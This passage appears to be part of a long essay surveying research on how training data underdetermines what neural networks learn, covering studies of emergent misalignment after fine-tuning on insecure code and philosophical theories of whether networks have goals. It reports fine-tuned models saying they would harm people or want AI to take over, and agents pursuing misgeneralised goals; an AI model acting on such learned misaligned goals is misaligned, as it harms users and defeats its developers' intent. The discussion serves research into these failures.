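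In another example, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Variants that people tend to inherit together predict a trait almost equally well, so researchers usually pick one from each group, and each predictor used a different set of picks. The predictors did about equally well on new British patients but varied much more on patients from other backgrounds, and their rankings in the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135). The researchers, not training, picked the variants, so the example shows how much the choice can matter but not how a network would make it.

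D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which relying on a misleading cue improves performance on the training data. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions in the images used to train one classifier, which learned to rely on the ink. Every training run should share a fault of this kind, whereas underspecification makes faults vary between runs. But a shared fault doesn't prove that relying on the cue improved training performance. In the tense task, almost all the word-by-word networks used the nearest noun, even though it predicted the answer no better than the subject did.

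### Rules that compete within one network

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small *transformers*, the design used in today's language models, on the question task, with 50 seeds for each version of the training data. Some versions included a second task, copying a sentence. All the networks got 100% on new sentences of the ordinary kind.

Without a copying task, all 50 networks failed to learn the main-verb rule. The result was the same when extra clauses in the sentences to copy came only at the end, as in "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". When the extra clause came between the subject and its verb, most networks learned the rule. Copying such a sentence doesn't show a network how to turn it into a question, but it does require the network to keep track of which verb belongs to which noun. The networks apparently reused this when forming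 questions. So data that fit both rules can still push a network towards one of them.

Fifty runs with the same result are strong evidence, but they don't rule out exceptions. If a share q of all possible runs would produce the other rule, the chance that none of 50 runs produces it is (1 − q)⁵⁰. This chance is below 5% only if q is more than about 6%, so the other rule could still turn up in one run out of 20.

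Qin and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of sentence in the copying task. When 10% of the sentences favoured the first-auxiliary rule and the rest favoured the main-verb rule, the networks that settled ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy on the cases that separate the rules. The other networks' accuracy on these cases kept swinging up and down during training, while their loss and their accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed steady.

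To measure the swings, the researchers tested each network every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes in its score from one test to the next. A network that scores 100% at every test gets 0. One that scores 20%, 80%, 30% and 90% changes by 60, 50 and 60 points, an average of about 57. The rule such a network ends up with depends on when training stops. Its changes resemble genetic drift among equally fit variants, because the loss doesn't favor one rule over another.

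The less a network had settled, the more often it ended with a score between the extremes, following the main-verb rule in some sentences and the first-auxiliary rule in others. If the copied sentences had fewer than five different grammatical structures, the networks settled on a mixture, applying the main-verb rule to structures that appeared in training but not to new ones. Their behavior was definite, but neither rule described it. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned a general rule.

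These were small networks with a tiny vocabulary, and larger ones may be more consistent. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took two versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 and replaced their final layers with random numbers. They then trained each version further from 80 random starting points, on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split between those that couldn't answer in the right format and those that did at least as well as guessing. Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter version did about as well as guessing or better. The smaller version became just as reliable when questions made up more than 20% of the data.

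Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different random seeds. The models first became more alike, then less alike. Late in training, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did.

So the spread probably shrinks as models and datasets grow, at least for skills needed to fit the training data. That trend is much weaker evidence about coextensive goals, because two large models could predict almost the same words on ordinary text and still act differently in situations that the text hardly covers.

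### Training on insecure code

Emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code, raises the same question for larger models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned version of GPT-4o responded to unrelated questions by saying it was willing to harm people or wanted AI to take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the researchers didn't find the effect in models trained on secure code.

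Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the effect appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they gave interesting results, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions that the team had chosen in advance.

The training examples fit at least two descriptions. A narrow one is "write insecure code when asked for code", and a broad one is "be a malicious assistant". Every example is a coding request, so none shows how the model should answer anything else. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Soligo and colleagues which found that models reach the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one, judged by measures of efficiency and stability.

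A model with two weights, g and s, can show how a broad solution could be easier to reach. Let its output be 3g + s on coding questions and 3g on all other questions, where 0 is good behaviour and 1 is bad. The 3 means that g, the general weight, already has a strong influence before fine-tuning. All the training examples are coding questions with a target of 1.

The purely narrow solution has g at 0 and s at 1. The purely broad one has g at ⅓ and s at 0, so it needs only a third as much change. As in the example with yards and feet, gradient descent from zero changes the more influential weight more, and it ends with g at 0.3 and s at 0.1. The output is then 1 on coding questions, which matches the examples, and 0.9 on all others. If the general weight's multiplier were ⅓ instead of 3, giving it less influence than the coding weight, the output on other questions would be 0.1.

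There is evidence that real models have something like a strong general weight. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a feature inside GPT-4o called the "toxic persona". In the text the model originally learned from, this feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing the feature was more effective at making the original model misaligned than increasing any other feature the researchers examined.

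*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four models whose parameters are public. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and adjusting single features brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

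The bias behind emergent misalignment therefore seems to come partly from the model's earlier training text, and not just from its architecture or optimiser. A model trained without any text about villains might well generalise differently from the same insecure code. This bias is harder to predict than those in the small models because it depends on an enormous amount of text.

### How often the broad solution appears

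Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether emergent misalignment happens reliably. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what they would do to somebody who had betrayed them. Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 for full alignment. The researchers measured misalignment as the average score after training on secure code minus the average after training on insecure code.

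Two of the 12 models had a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three had one with a single seed:

| Model | Parameters | One seed | Other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
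| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the results for the last three models inconsistent. But the effect has the same direction in every row, and an effect that isn't statistically significant can still be real. The table is good evidence that the size of the effect varies with the seed, and weaker evidence that some seeds produce the narrow solution and others the broad one. Two runs that agree are also weak evidence of consistency, because by the same calculation as for the 50 question-forming networks, up to three quarters of all runs could still give a different result.

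The researchers also tested the models at intervals during training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last test before misalignment appeared. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level at step 8 of 40, and its alignment then got sharply worse. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe test came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. Stopping at step 20 would have produced a model with no detectable misalignment from the first seed and a misaligned model from the second.

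The model with g and s can't explain this delay, because in that model the bad behaviour spreads to other questions from the first step. Zhang and colleagues found a more gradual pattern in most of their experiments, with misalignment increasing as the training loss fell. If further training makes a model broadly misaligned and lowers its loss, the loss itself may favour the broad solution, in which case emergent misalignment isn't a clean example of a tie.

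Zhang and colleagues also checked whether an irrelevant change could lead to the narrow solution. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied the *learning schedule*, which is how the step size changes during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and better alignment than the other. The largest gap in alignment was small, and it shrank as they asked the models more questions. The schedule therefore made little difference, as one would expect if the bias towards the broad solution is strong. They add that all the schedules may have led to the same region of parameters, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about solutions elsewhere.

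### Misaligned in some answers

Even a model that has learned the broad solution doesn't always behave badly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 168 questions from models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports examples. The questions were on other subjects. The shares of misaligned answers were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% respectively, so "be a malicious assistant" is a poor description of any of these models.

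A model could reach 27% by always answering the same 27% of questions badly, or by answering every question badly 27% of the time. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100 depending on the question. They also found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. The mixture is therefore partly predictable, and it depends on the model as well as on the new examples.

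Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment often showed very different mixes of the eight kinds. Researchers who compare seeds only by overall rate could therefore wrongly conclude that training gave the same result each time.

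Other studies have repeated training on identical data and compared how the resulting models behave. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset. Fine-tuning always made the models more willing to give harmful answers, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured how far models share human reasoning biases, using three seeds for each model. Some biases hardly changed between seeds, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

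The same set of runs can agree completely on one behaviour and disagree on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters three times to reason in Greek. All three versions reasoned in Greek every time, and at about the same length. But the share of problems on which they never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. The training examples presumably showed Greek reasoning throughout, so they didn't leave the language to be decided by inductive bias. Training settled much less firmly whether a model would finish with an answer, and the runs' agreement on language didn't indicate that they would differ on this.

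## Whether settled behaviour amounts to a settled goal

Suppose training always produced the same network, and we had a table of what it would do with every possible input. The table for the CoinRun agent would show it running past a moved coin to the end of the level. We still couldn't tell whether the agent was trying to reach the right-hand side of the screen, or was trying to get the coin and looking for it in the wrong place.

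Philosophers have argued about the same question in animals since the 1980s. Many of them take the teleosemantic approach that Fodor attacked, on which a state's content depends on what selection or learning favoured it for. Its main attraction is that it allows for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of somebody who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and mistakes it for a cat. If a mental state were about whatever causes it, this person's state would be about anything that is either a cat or crumpled paper, and nobody could misperceive anything. A function provides a standard that doesn't depend on what happens on one occasion. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and a state can have the function of occurring when a cat is there even if paper sets it off.

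We need a standard of this kind to call the CoinRun agent mistaken about the coin. The table lists what the agent would do, but not what would count as correct.

### Two readings of the frog

When something small and dark moves past a frog, its eyes and brain produce a state that makes its tongue shoot out. Sober's causal test doesn't settle what this state is about, because selection favoured the frog's visual system both for detecting small dark things and for getting the frog fed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to choose between these two functions.

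The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that what a state means depends on what the system using it needed in order to succeed. The frog's prey-catching system uses the state to feed the frog, and in the past it succeeded only when there was food where the tongue went. The state therefore means that food is there, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. The state doesn't have to be a reliable sign of food, as long as food was there often enough for frogs to benefit.

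Karen Neander, another philosopher, asks what the state responds to. A frog's visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. Selection favoured systems that respond to small, dark, moving things. On Neander's theory, the state means that such a thing is there, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Frogs can still make other mistakes, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

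Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. These kimu enjoy it, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way", because it helped the kimu avoid snorf. But these kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if somebody planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, they would eagerly walk towards it.

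Millikan accepts this result. She thinks we have to distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could never think of something as food, because nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than watching the sunrise. One can reply that people often climb hills to watch the sunrise, and that a wish to avoid snorf doesn't explain why a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf.

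### Two goals from one training run

Planting the flag among the snorf is the same kind of test as moving the coin. Suppose the CoinRun agent has an internal state that keeps it running and jumping to the right. The later parts of the network turn this state into moves, and in training those moves earned points only because there was a coin at the end of the level. Millikan's approach therefore suggests that the state means "there is a coin that way". On that reading, the agent was wrong about where the coin was when the researchers moved it.

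Neander's approach gives a different answer. Hiding the coin hardly changed the agent's reward, so the state probably doesn't respond to coins. It may respond to open ground ahead, or to some other, unidentified feature of the screen. In that case the state means something like "the way is clear to the right", and an agent that runs past a coin is not mistaken.

| | Millikan's approach | Neander's approach |
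|---|---|---|
| The frog's state | There is food there | Something small, dark and moving is there |
| The frog snaps at a pellet | A mistake | Not a mistake |
| The kimu's state | Fewer snorf this way | Red this way |
| The agent's state | There is a coin that way | The way is clear to the right |
| The agent runs past a coin | A mistake | Not a mistake |

The agent's training history and everything it would do are the same in both columns. The columns differ only in which of its actions count as errors.

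Both of these readings treat the agent's state as a kind of perception, whereas a goal is more like a desire. David Papineau's version of teleosemantics starts from desires. He holds that a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it. Training strengthened the tendency to go right because going right led to the coin, so on Papineau's account the agent's goal would presumably be to get the coin.

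The usual objection to Papineau is that people can want sex without wanting babies, even though selection favoured sex because it produced babies. The objection is even more serious for CoinRun. If a network's goal is always whatever training rewarded, then no network can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, and every case of goal misgeneralisation becomes one of pursuing the right goal badly. That would change how we describe the CoinRun agent, but the agent would still run past the coin.

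Millikan's approach has a related difficulty because success usually depends on many conditions at once. A fly didn't help the frog if it carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby. Critics say that the frog's state would then have to mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Likewise, the agent earned nothing if an enemy killed it before it reached the coin, but it would be strange to include the absence of enemies in its goal.

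### Random changes and directed ones

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply teleosemantics to language models. Natural selection tends to keep traits that increase fitness, and training tends to keep parameter settings that reduce prediction errors. They suggest that a setting's function is whatever it does to reduce the loss. They point out that mutations are random while gradient descent moves parameters toward lower loss, but they don't think this difference matters. In both cases, they say, the process "creates a clear sense of a goal" and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

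This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks only living things can have functions. But the clear goal here, lowering the loss, belongs to the training process. In CoinRun it was clear what training rewarded, and we could still read the agent's state in two ways. If the difference between random and directed changes is irrelevant, it can't be a reason to think a network's goal is more definite than a frog's.

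Because gradient descent makes directed changes, the functions of a network's *parts* may be more definite than those of an organism's. Natural selection can spread a useless gene that sits next to a useful one. In gradient descent, if a parameter has no effect on the outputs in training, the slope of the loss with respect to it is zero, so the loss does not cause it to change. Training is therefore less likely to reinforce a part of a network merely because its neighbours are useful.

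However, this doesn't help when two goals are tied. In the small model with the coin and the wall, gradient descent credited both weights equally for the same success.

### Goals that come only from some kinds of learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, agrees that learning can give a network functions, but thinks that only some kinds of learning give it goals. He starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. A bird that happens to peck at red pellets and likes the taste will learn to peck at them whenever it sees them. Dretske counts this pecking as action because an internal state causes it, and learning linked that state to pecking because the state correlates with the presence of red pellets.

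Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, would also count. AlexNet learned to label pictures of pandas "panda" because some internal pattern correlates with such pictures. It has the function of sorting pictures into 1,000 categories, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. A heart also has a function, but nobody thinks it is an agent.

AlexNet trained by *supervised learning*, in which the program supplies the right answer each time and the network's answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action can change the situations that the agent meets later, and its reward may come only after many more steps. One method, called Q-learning, deals with this by keeping an estimate Q of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every action, the program moves the estimate in the direction of this difference:

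R + γ × Q(next) − Q(now)

R is the immediate reward, Q(now) is the old estimate for the action, and Q(next) is the estimate for the best action available afterwards. γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose an agent can either take 1 point, which ends the game, or jump over a pit. The jump earns nothing, but on the other side the agent can take 10 points, which also ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update covers half the difference. The first time the agent takes the 10 points, its estimate for doing so rises to 5. The next time it jumps the pit, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for jumping rises to 2.25. Its estimate for taking the single point can never exceed 1, so jumping now has the higher estimate.

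For Butlin, a system has goals only if it learned to act as it does through a process that takes account of the later effects of its actions. It can keep its goals after training stops, because that earlier learning still explains what it does.

On Butlin's view, a network's settled behaviour doesn't determine whether it has a goal at all. Engineers could record what a reinforcement learning agent does in every situation and train a second network, by supervised learning, to copy it. A perfect copy would do the same thing as the original in every situation. Butlin holds that the original would be an agent and the copy would not, because the copy's training only compared each move with the right answer.

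Teleosemantic theories lead to similar results. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, particles collide by chance and form an exact replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman talks just as Davidson would, but he has no history of selection or learning, so on these theories he has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this hard to accept. Some teleosemanticists reply that a liquid could look and taste just like water without being water, and that having thoughts may likewise depend on something we can't observe in the replica.

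If a random number generator happened to produce the CoinRun agent's exact parameters, the resulting agent would be a software version of Swampman. It would run past the coin every time. Defenders of history-based theories may be right that the word "goal" does not apply to it, but one could predict its behaviour without knowing its origins.

Butlin doesn't count language models as agents after their first stage of training, in which they predict the next word of existing text, because their predictions don't affect what text comes next. He was writing about models such as GPT-3. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, including on tasks that take a model many steps, and models trained this way would probably pass his test.

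Even if they do, the test doesn't determine which goals they have. Butlin's standard of success for an agent is its total reward, so by that standard the CoinRun agent fails when it runs past the coin. But he says he isn't trying to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act towards a goal rather than from habit. His account therefore allows that the agent learned only to go right. It also gives networks no advantage over animals, which learn from rewards too.

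### Accepting more than one content

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, thinks we may not have to choose between Millikan's answer and Neander's. When the frog's ancestors caught something, it was both a passing speck and an insect. Bergman suggests that the state has both contents, each with its own standard. A frog that snaps at a pellet meets one standard and fails the other.

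The two contents are useful for different purposes. The frog's state is better evidence of a passing speck than of an insect, but an insect's presence makes better sense of the frog's snapping. A vision scientist might therefore say that the frog sees a speck, while a scientist who studies feeding might say that it sees an insect, and neither would be wrong. Papineau also thinks that indeterminate content may be harmless in animals that don't have separate beliefs and desires.

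Bergman admits that his approach allows some unwelcome contents. The frog's ancestors also succeeded only when an image of the fly fell on the retina, but hardly anyone thinks the frog's state is about the retina. He leaves open whether to accept this or to look for a stricter theory.

He also discusses a problem that Manolo Martínez raised, which resembles the one in CoinRun. Suppose a speck flies past too fast for any frog to catch. Many rules for matching the frog's states to the world give the same result in every case in which its ancestors succeeded, but different results in this one. We can't pick the rule that would lead to success, because no rule would let the frog catch the speck.

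Some of the rival rules are as artificial as "grue", such as one that matches the frog's state to insects before a certain date and to metal pellets after it. Bergman thinks teleosemanticists can exclude such rules by distinguishing natural from artificial similarities, a distinction philosophers need for many other purposes anyway. This doesn't help with CoinRun, because "the coin" and "the right-hand end" are both natural descriptions of where the agent was going. CoinRun has one advantage over the fast speck. An agent could have earned points by turning back, so the game's code settles what would have counted as success, though the agent never learned to achieve it.

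Accepting several contents is also harder with goals than with perceptions. An insect is a speck, so one flick of the tongue can be correct under both contents. But if the coin is behind the agent, it must go left to get the coin, so it cannot both get the coin and keep going right. We can judge the agent by both standards and report that it met one and failed the other, but saying that it *has* both goals would be misleading, because its behaviour shows no sign of conflict between them.

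### Looking for the property that explains the others

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga tries to find a single content for a mental state. He thinks scientists and ordinary people generally treat a mental state as having one, even when they disagree about what it is. His main example is a dragonfly, which has neurons that fire when a small target moves across its view in a certain direction. When they fire, the dragonfly chases the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time.

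Suppose for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. Artiga first follows Millikan and asks what the dragonfly's catching system needed. This excludes the pattern of light on the insect's eye, since the system has to catch a mosquito. It still leaves several properties of the mosquito that helped, such as being small, being nutritious, not being poisonous and being a mosquito.

Artiga then chooses the property that best explains why the others occur together. He illustrates this with cystic fibrosis, which causes inflamed lungs and can cause infertility, though neither symptom explains the disease. Similarly, being a mosquito explains why the dragonfly's prey is small and nutritious, but many small or nutritious things are not mosquitoes.

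In CoinRun, the object at the end of the level is a coin, is worth 10 points and is on the far right. Given the game's code, being a coin explains why the object is worth points, while being on the far right explains neither of the other properties. Artiga suggests that we can sometimes simply count such explanations, and here the count favours being a coin over being on the far right.

But the result depends on which properties we list. The coin is also beyond the last obstacle, and being on the far right explains that. If we include this property, the two candidates tie, with one point each. Artiga says that in a tie the content includes both properties. The agent's state would then be about a coin on the far right, which leaves open what it is about when the coin is somewhere else.

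A more general problem may make Artiga's method work less well for networks. A mosquito's size and food value go together because of what a mosquito is. The coin and the right-hand end go together only because a program put the coin there, and neither explains the other. Training sets contain many such links, so on his account a network trained on artificial data may have less definite content than a dragonfly does.

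### Whether a goal is more than a pattern of behaviour

Belrose and Pope, who criticised the counting argument, would not expect any of these theories to find the agent's real goal. In their view, goals are just patterns of behaviour. Once we know the agent runs right on every screen, we can say its goal is to go right, and there is nothing left to discover. This view has the clear advantages that a perfect copy has the same goal as the original and that we don't need to know how either came about.

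Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as desires, so a complete table of an agent's outputs can fit more than one goal. An agent that wanted to go right would run right on every screen, but so would an agent that wanted the coin and was convinced, whatever it saw, that the coin was at the right-hand end. Belrose and Pope could reply that the first description is simpler and that we don't need the second. This seems correct for the CoinRun agent, which does nothing else that would depend on a belief about coins. The reply is weaker for a language model, which can answer questions about where the coin is as well as go and look for it.

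Others, including Hubinger and colleagues, define goals by a system's inner workings. Two networks could give the same output on every screen and still work differently. One might locate the end of the level and plan a route to it, while the other might only have learned to keep going and jump over obstacles.

The difference between two networks that now behave alike matters because further training can change them in different ways. If one already represented the coin's position without acting on it, training on a few levels with the coin moved might be enough to change its behaviour, while the other would first have to learn to recognise coins. The table of outputs covers only how the networks behave with their current parameters.

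### What researchers could learn by looking inside

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that shows how researchers can test for an internal representation. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. They trained a *probe*, a separate program that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

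The probe alone doesn't prove that the model uses a representation of the board, because the probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves inside the model. So the researchers edited the model's internal activity to change the colour of a square, and the model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This shows that the model was using the representation. Later research has found that models can do well on tests of this kind even when their internal representations of the world are not fully coherent.

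Researchers could do the same with CoinRun by training a probe to find the coin's position, then editing that position inside the agent without changing the screen. If the agent turned round, the coin's position must have been steering it. If the probe found the coin but the edit had no effect, the agent would be registering the coin without pursuing it. The invisible-coin experiment makes the second result more likely.

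Such experiments can show what a state responds to and what it causes. On Neander's approach, this comes close to showing what the state means. On Millikan's, one would also need to know why training favoured the state, which editing the finished network cannot show.

In the 2026 study of emergent misalignment by Vetter and colleagues, for example, strengthening one internal feature was enough to cause misaligned answers, so the misbehaviour is not just a pattern that observers find in the outputs. But it is unclear whether the feature amounts to a goal. It presumably helped the model predict stories about villains, so one could read its activation either as a claim about the text ("a villain is speaking") or as a wish to do harm. When the model writes its own answer, both readings fit what the feature does.

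Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar conclusion about language models in general. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world, but leave open whether they have desires. They think this depends on whether what the models write is stable enough that goals best explain it, and they call the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive. Asking the model may not help, since Baines and colleagues' Charter model hardly changed its stated preferences when its choices changed.

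### Whether networks have the more definite goals

None of these theories gives networks in general more definite goals than organisms. On Millikan's approach, CoinRun seems to favour networks, because the code shows that the coin earned the points. But it was just as definite that frogs needed food. Other kinds of training are less favourable. In Baines and colleagues' ambiguous fine-tuning examples, the right answer was always both the cheapest ship and the one that the charter required, so nothing singled out either property the way the points singled out the coin.

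On Neander's approach, there is a fact about what the state responds to in both organisms and networks, though researchers can discover it more easily in networks.

Language models raise a further problem because their training has several stages. A penguin's flippers descend from limbs that selection once favoured for flight, but nobody thinks their function today is to fly. To deal with such cases, some philosophers count only recent selection when they say what a trait is for. This rule is hard to apply to a feature that first helped a model to predict stories about villains, then helped it to fit examples of insecure code, and might later earn it rewards in reinforcement learning. If only the last stage counts, a few days of training could change what the feature means without changing the feature itself. If every stage counts, the feature may have several functions, and the theories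 would need a way to choose among them.
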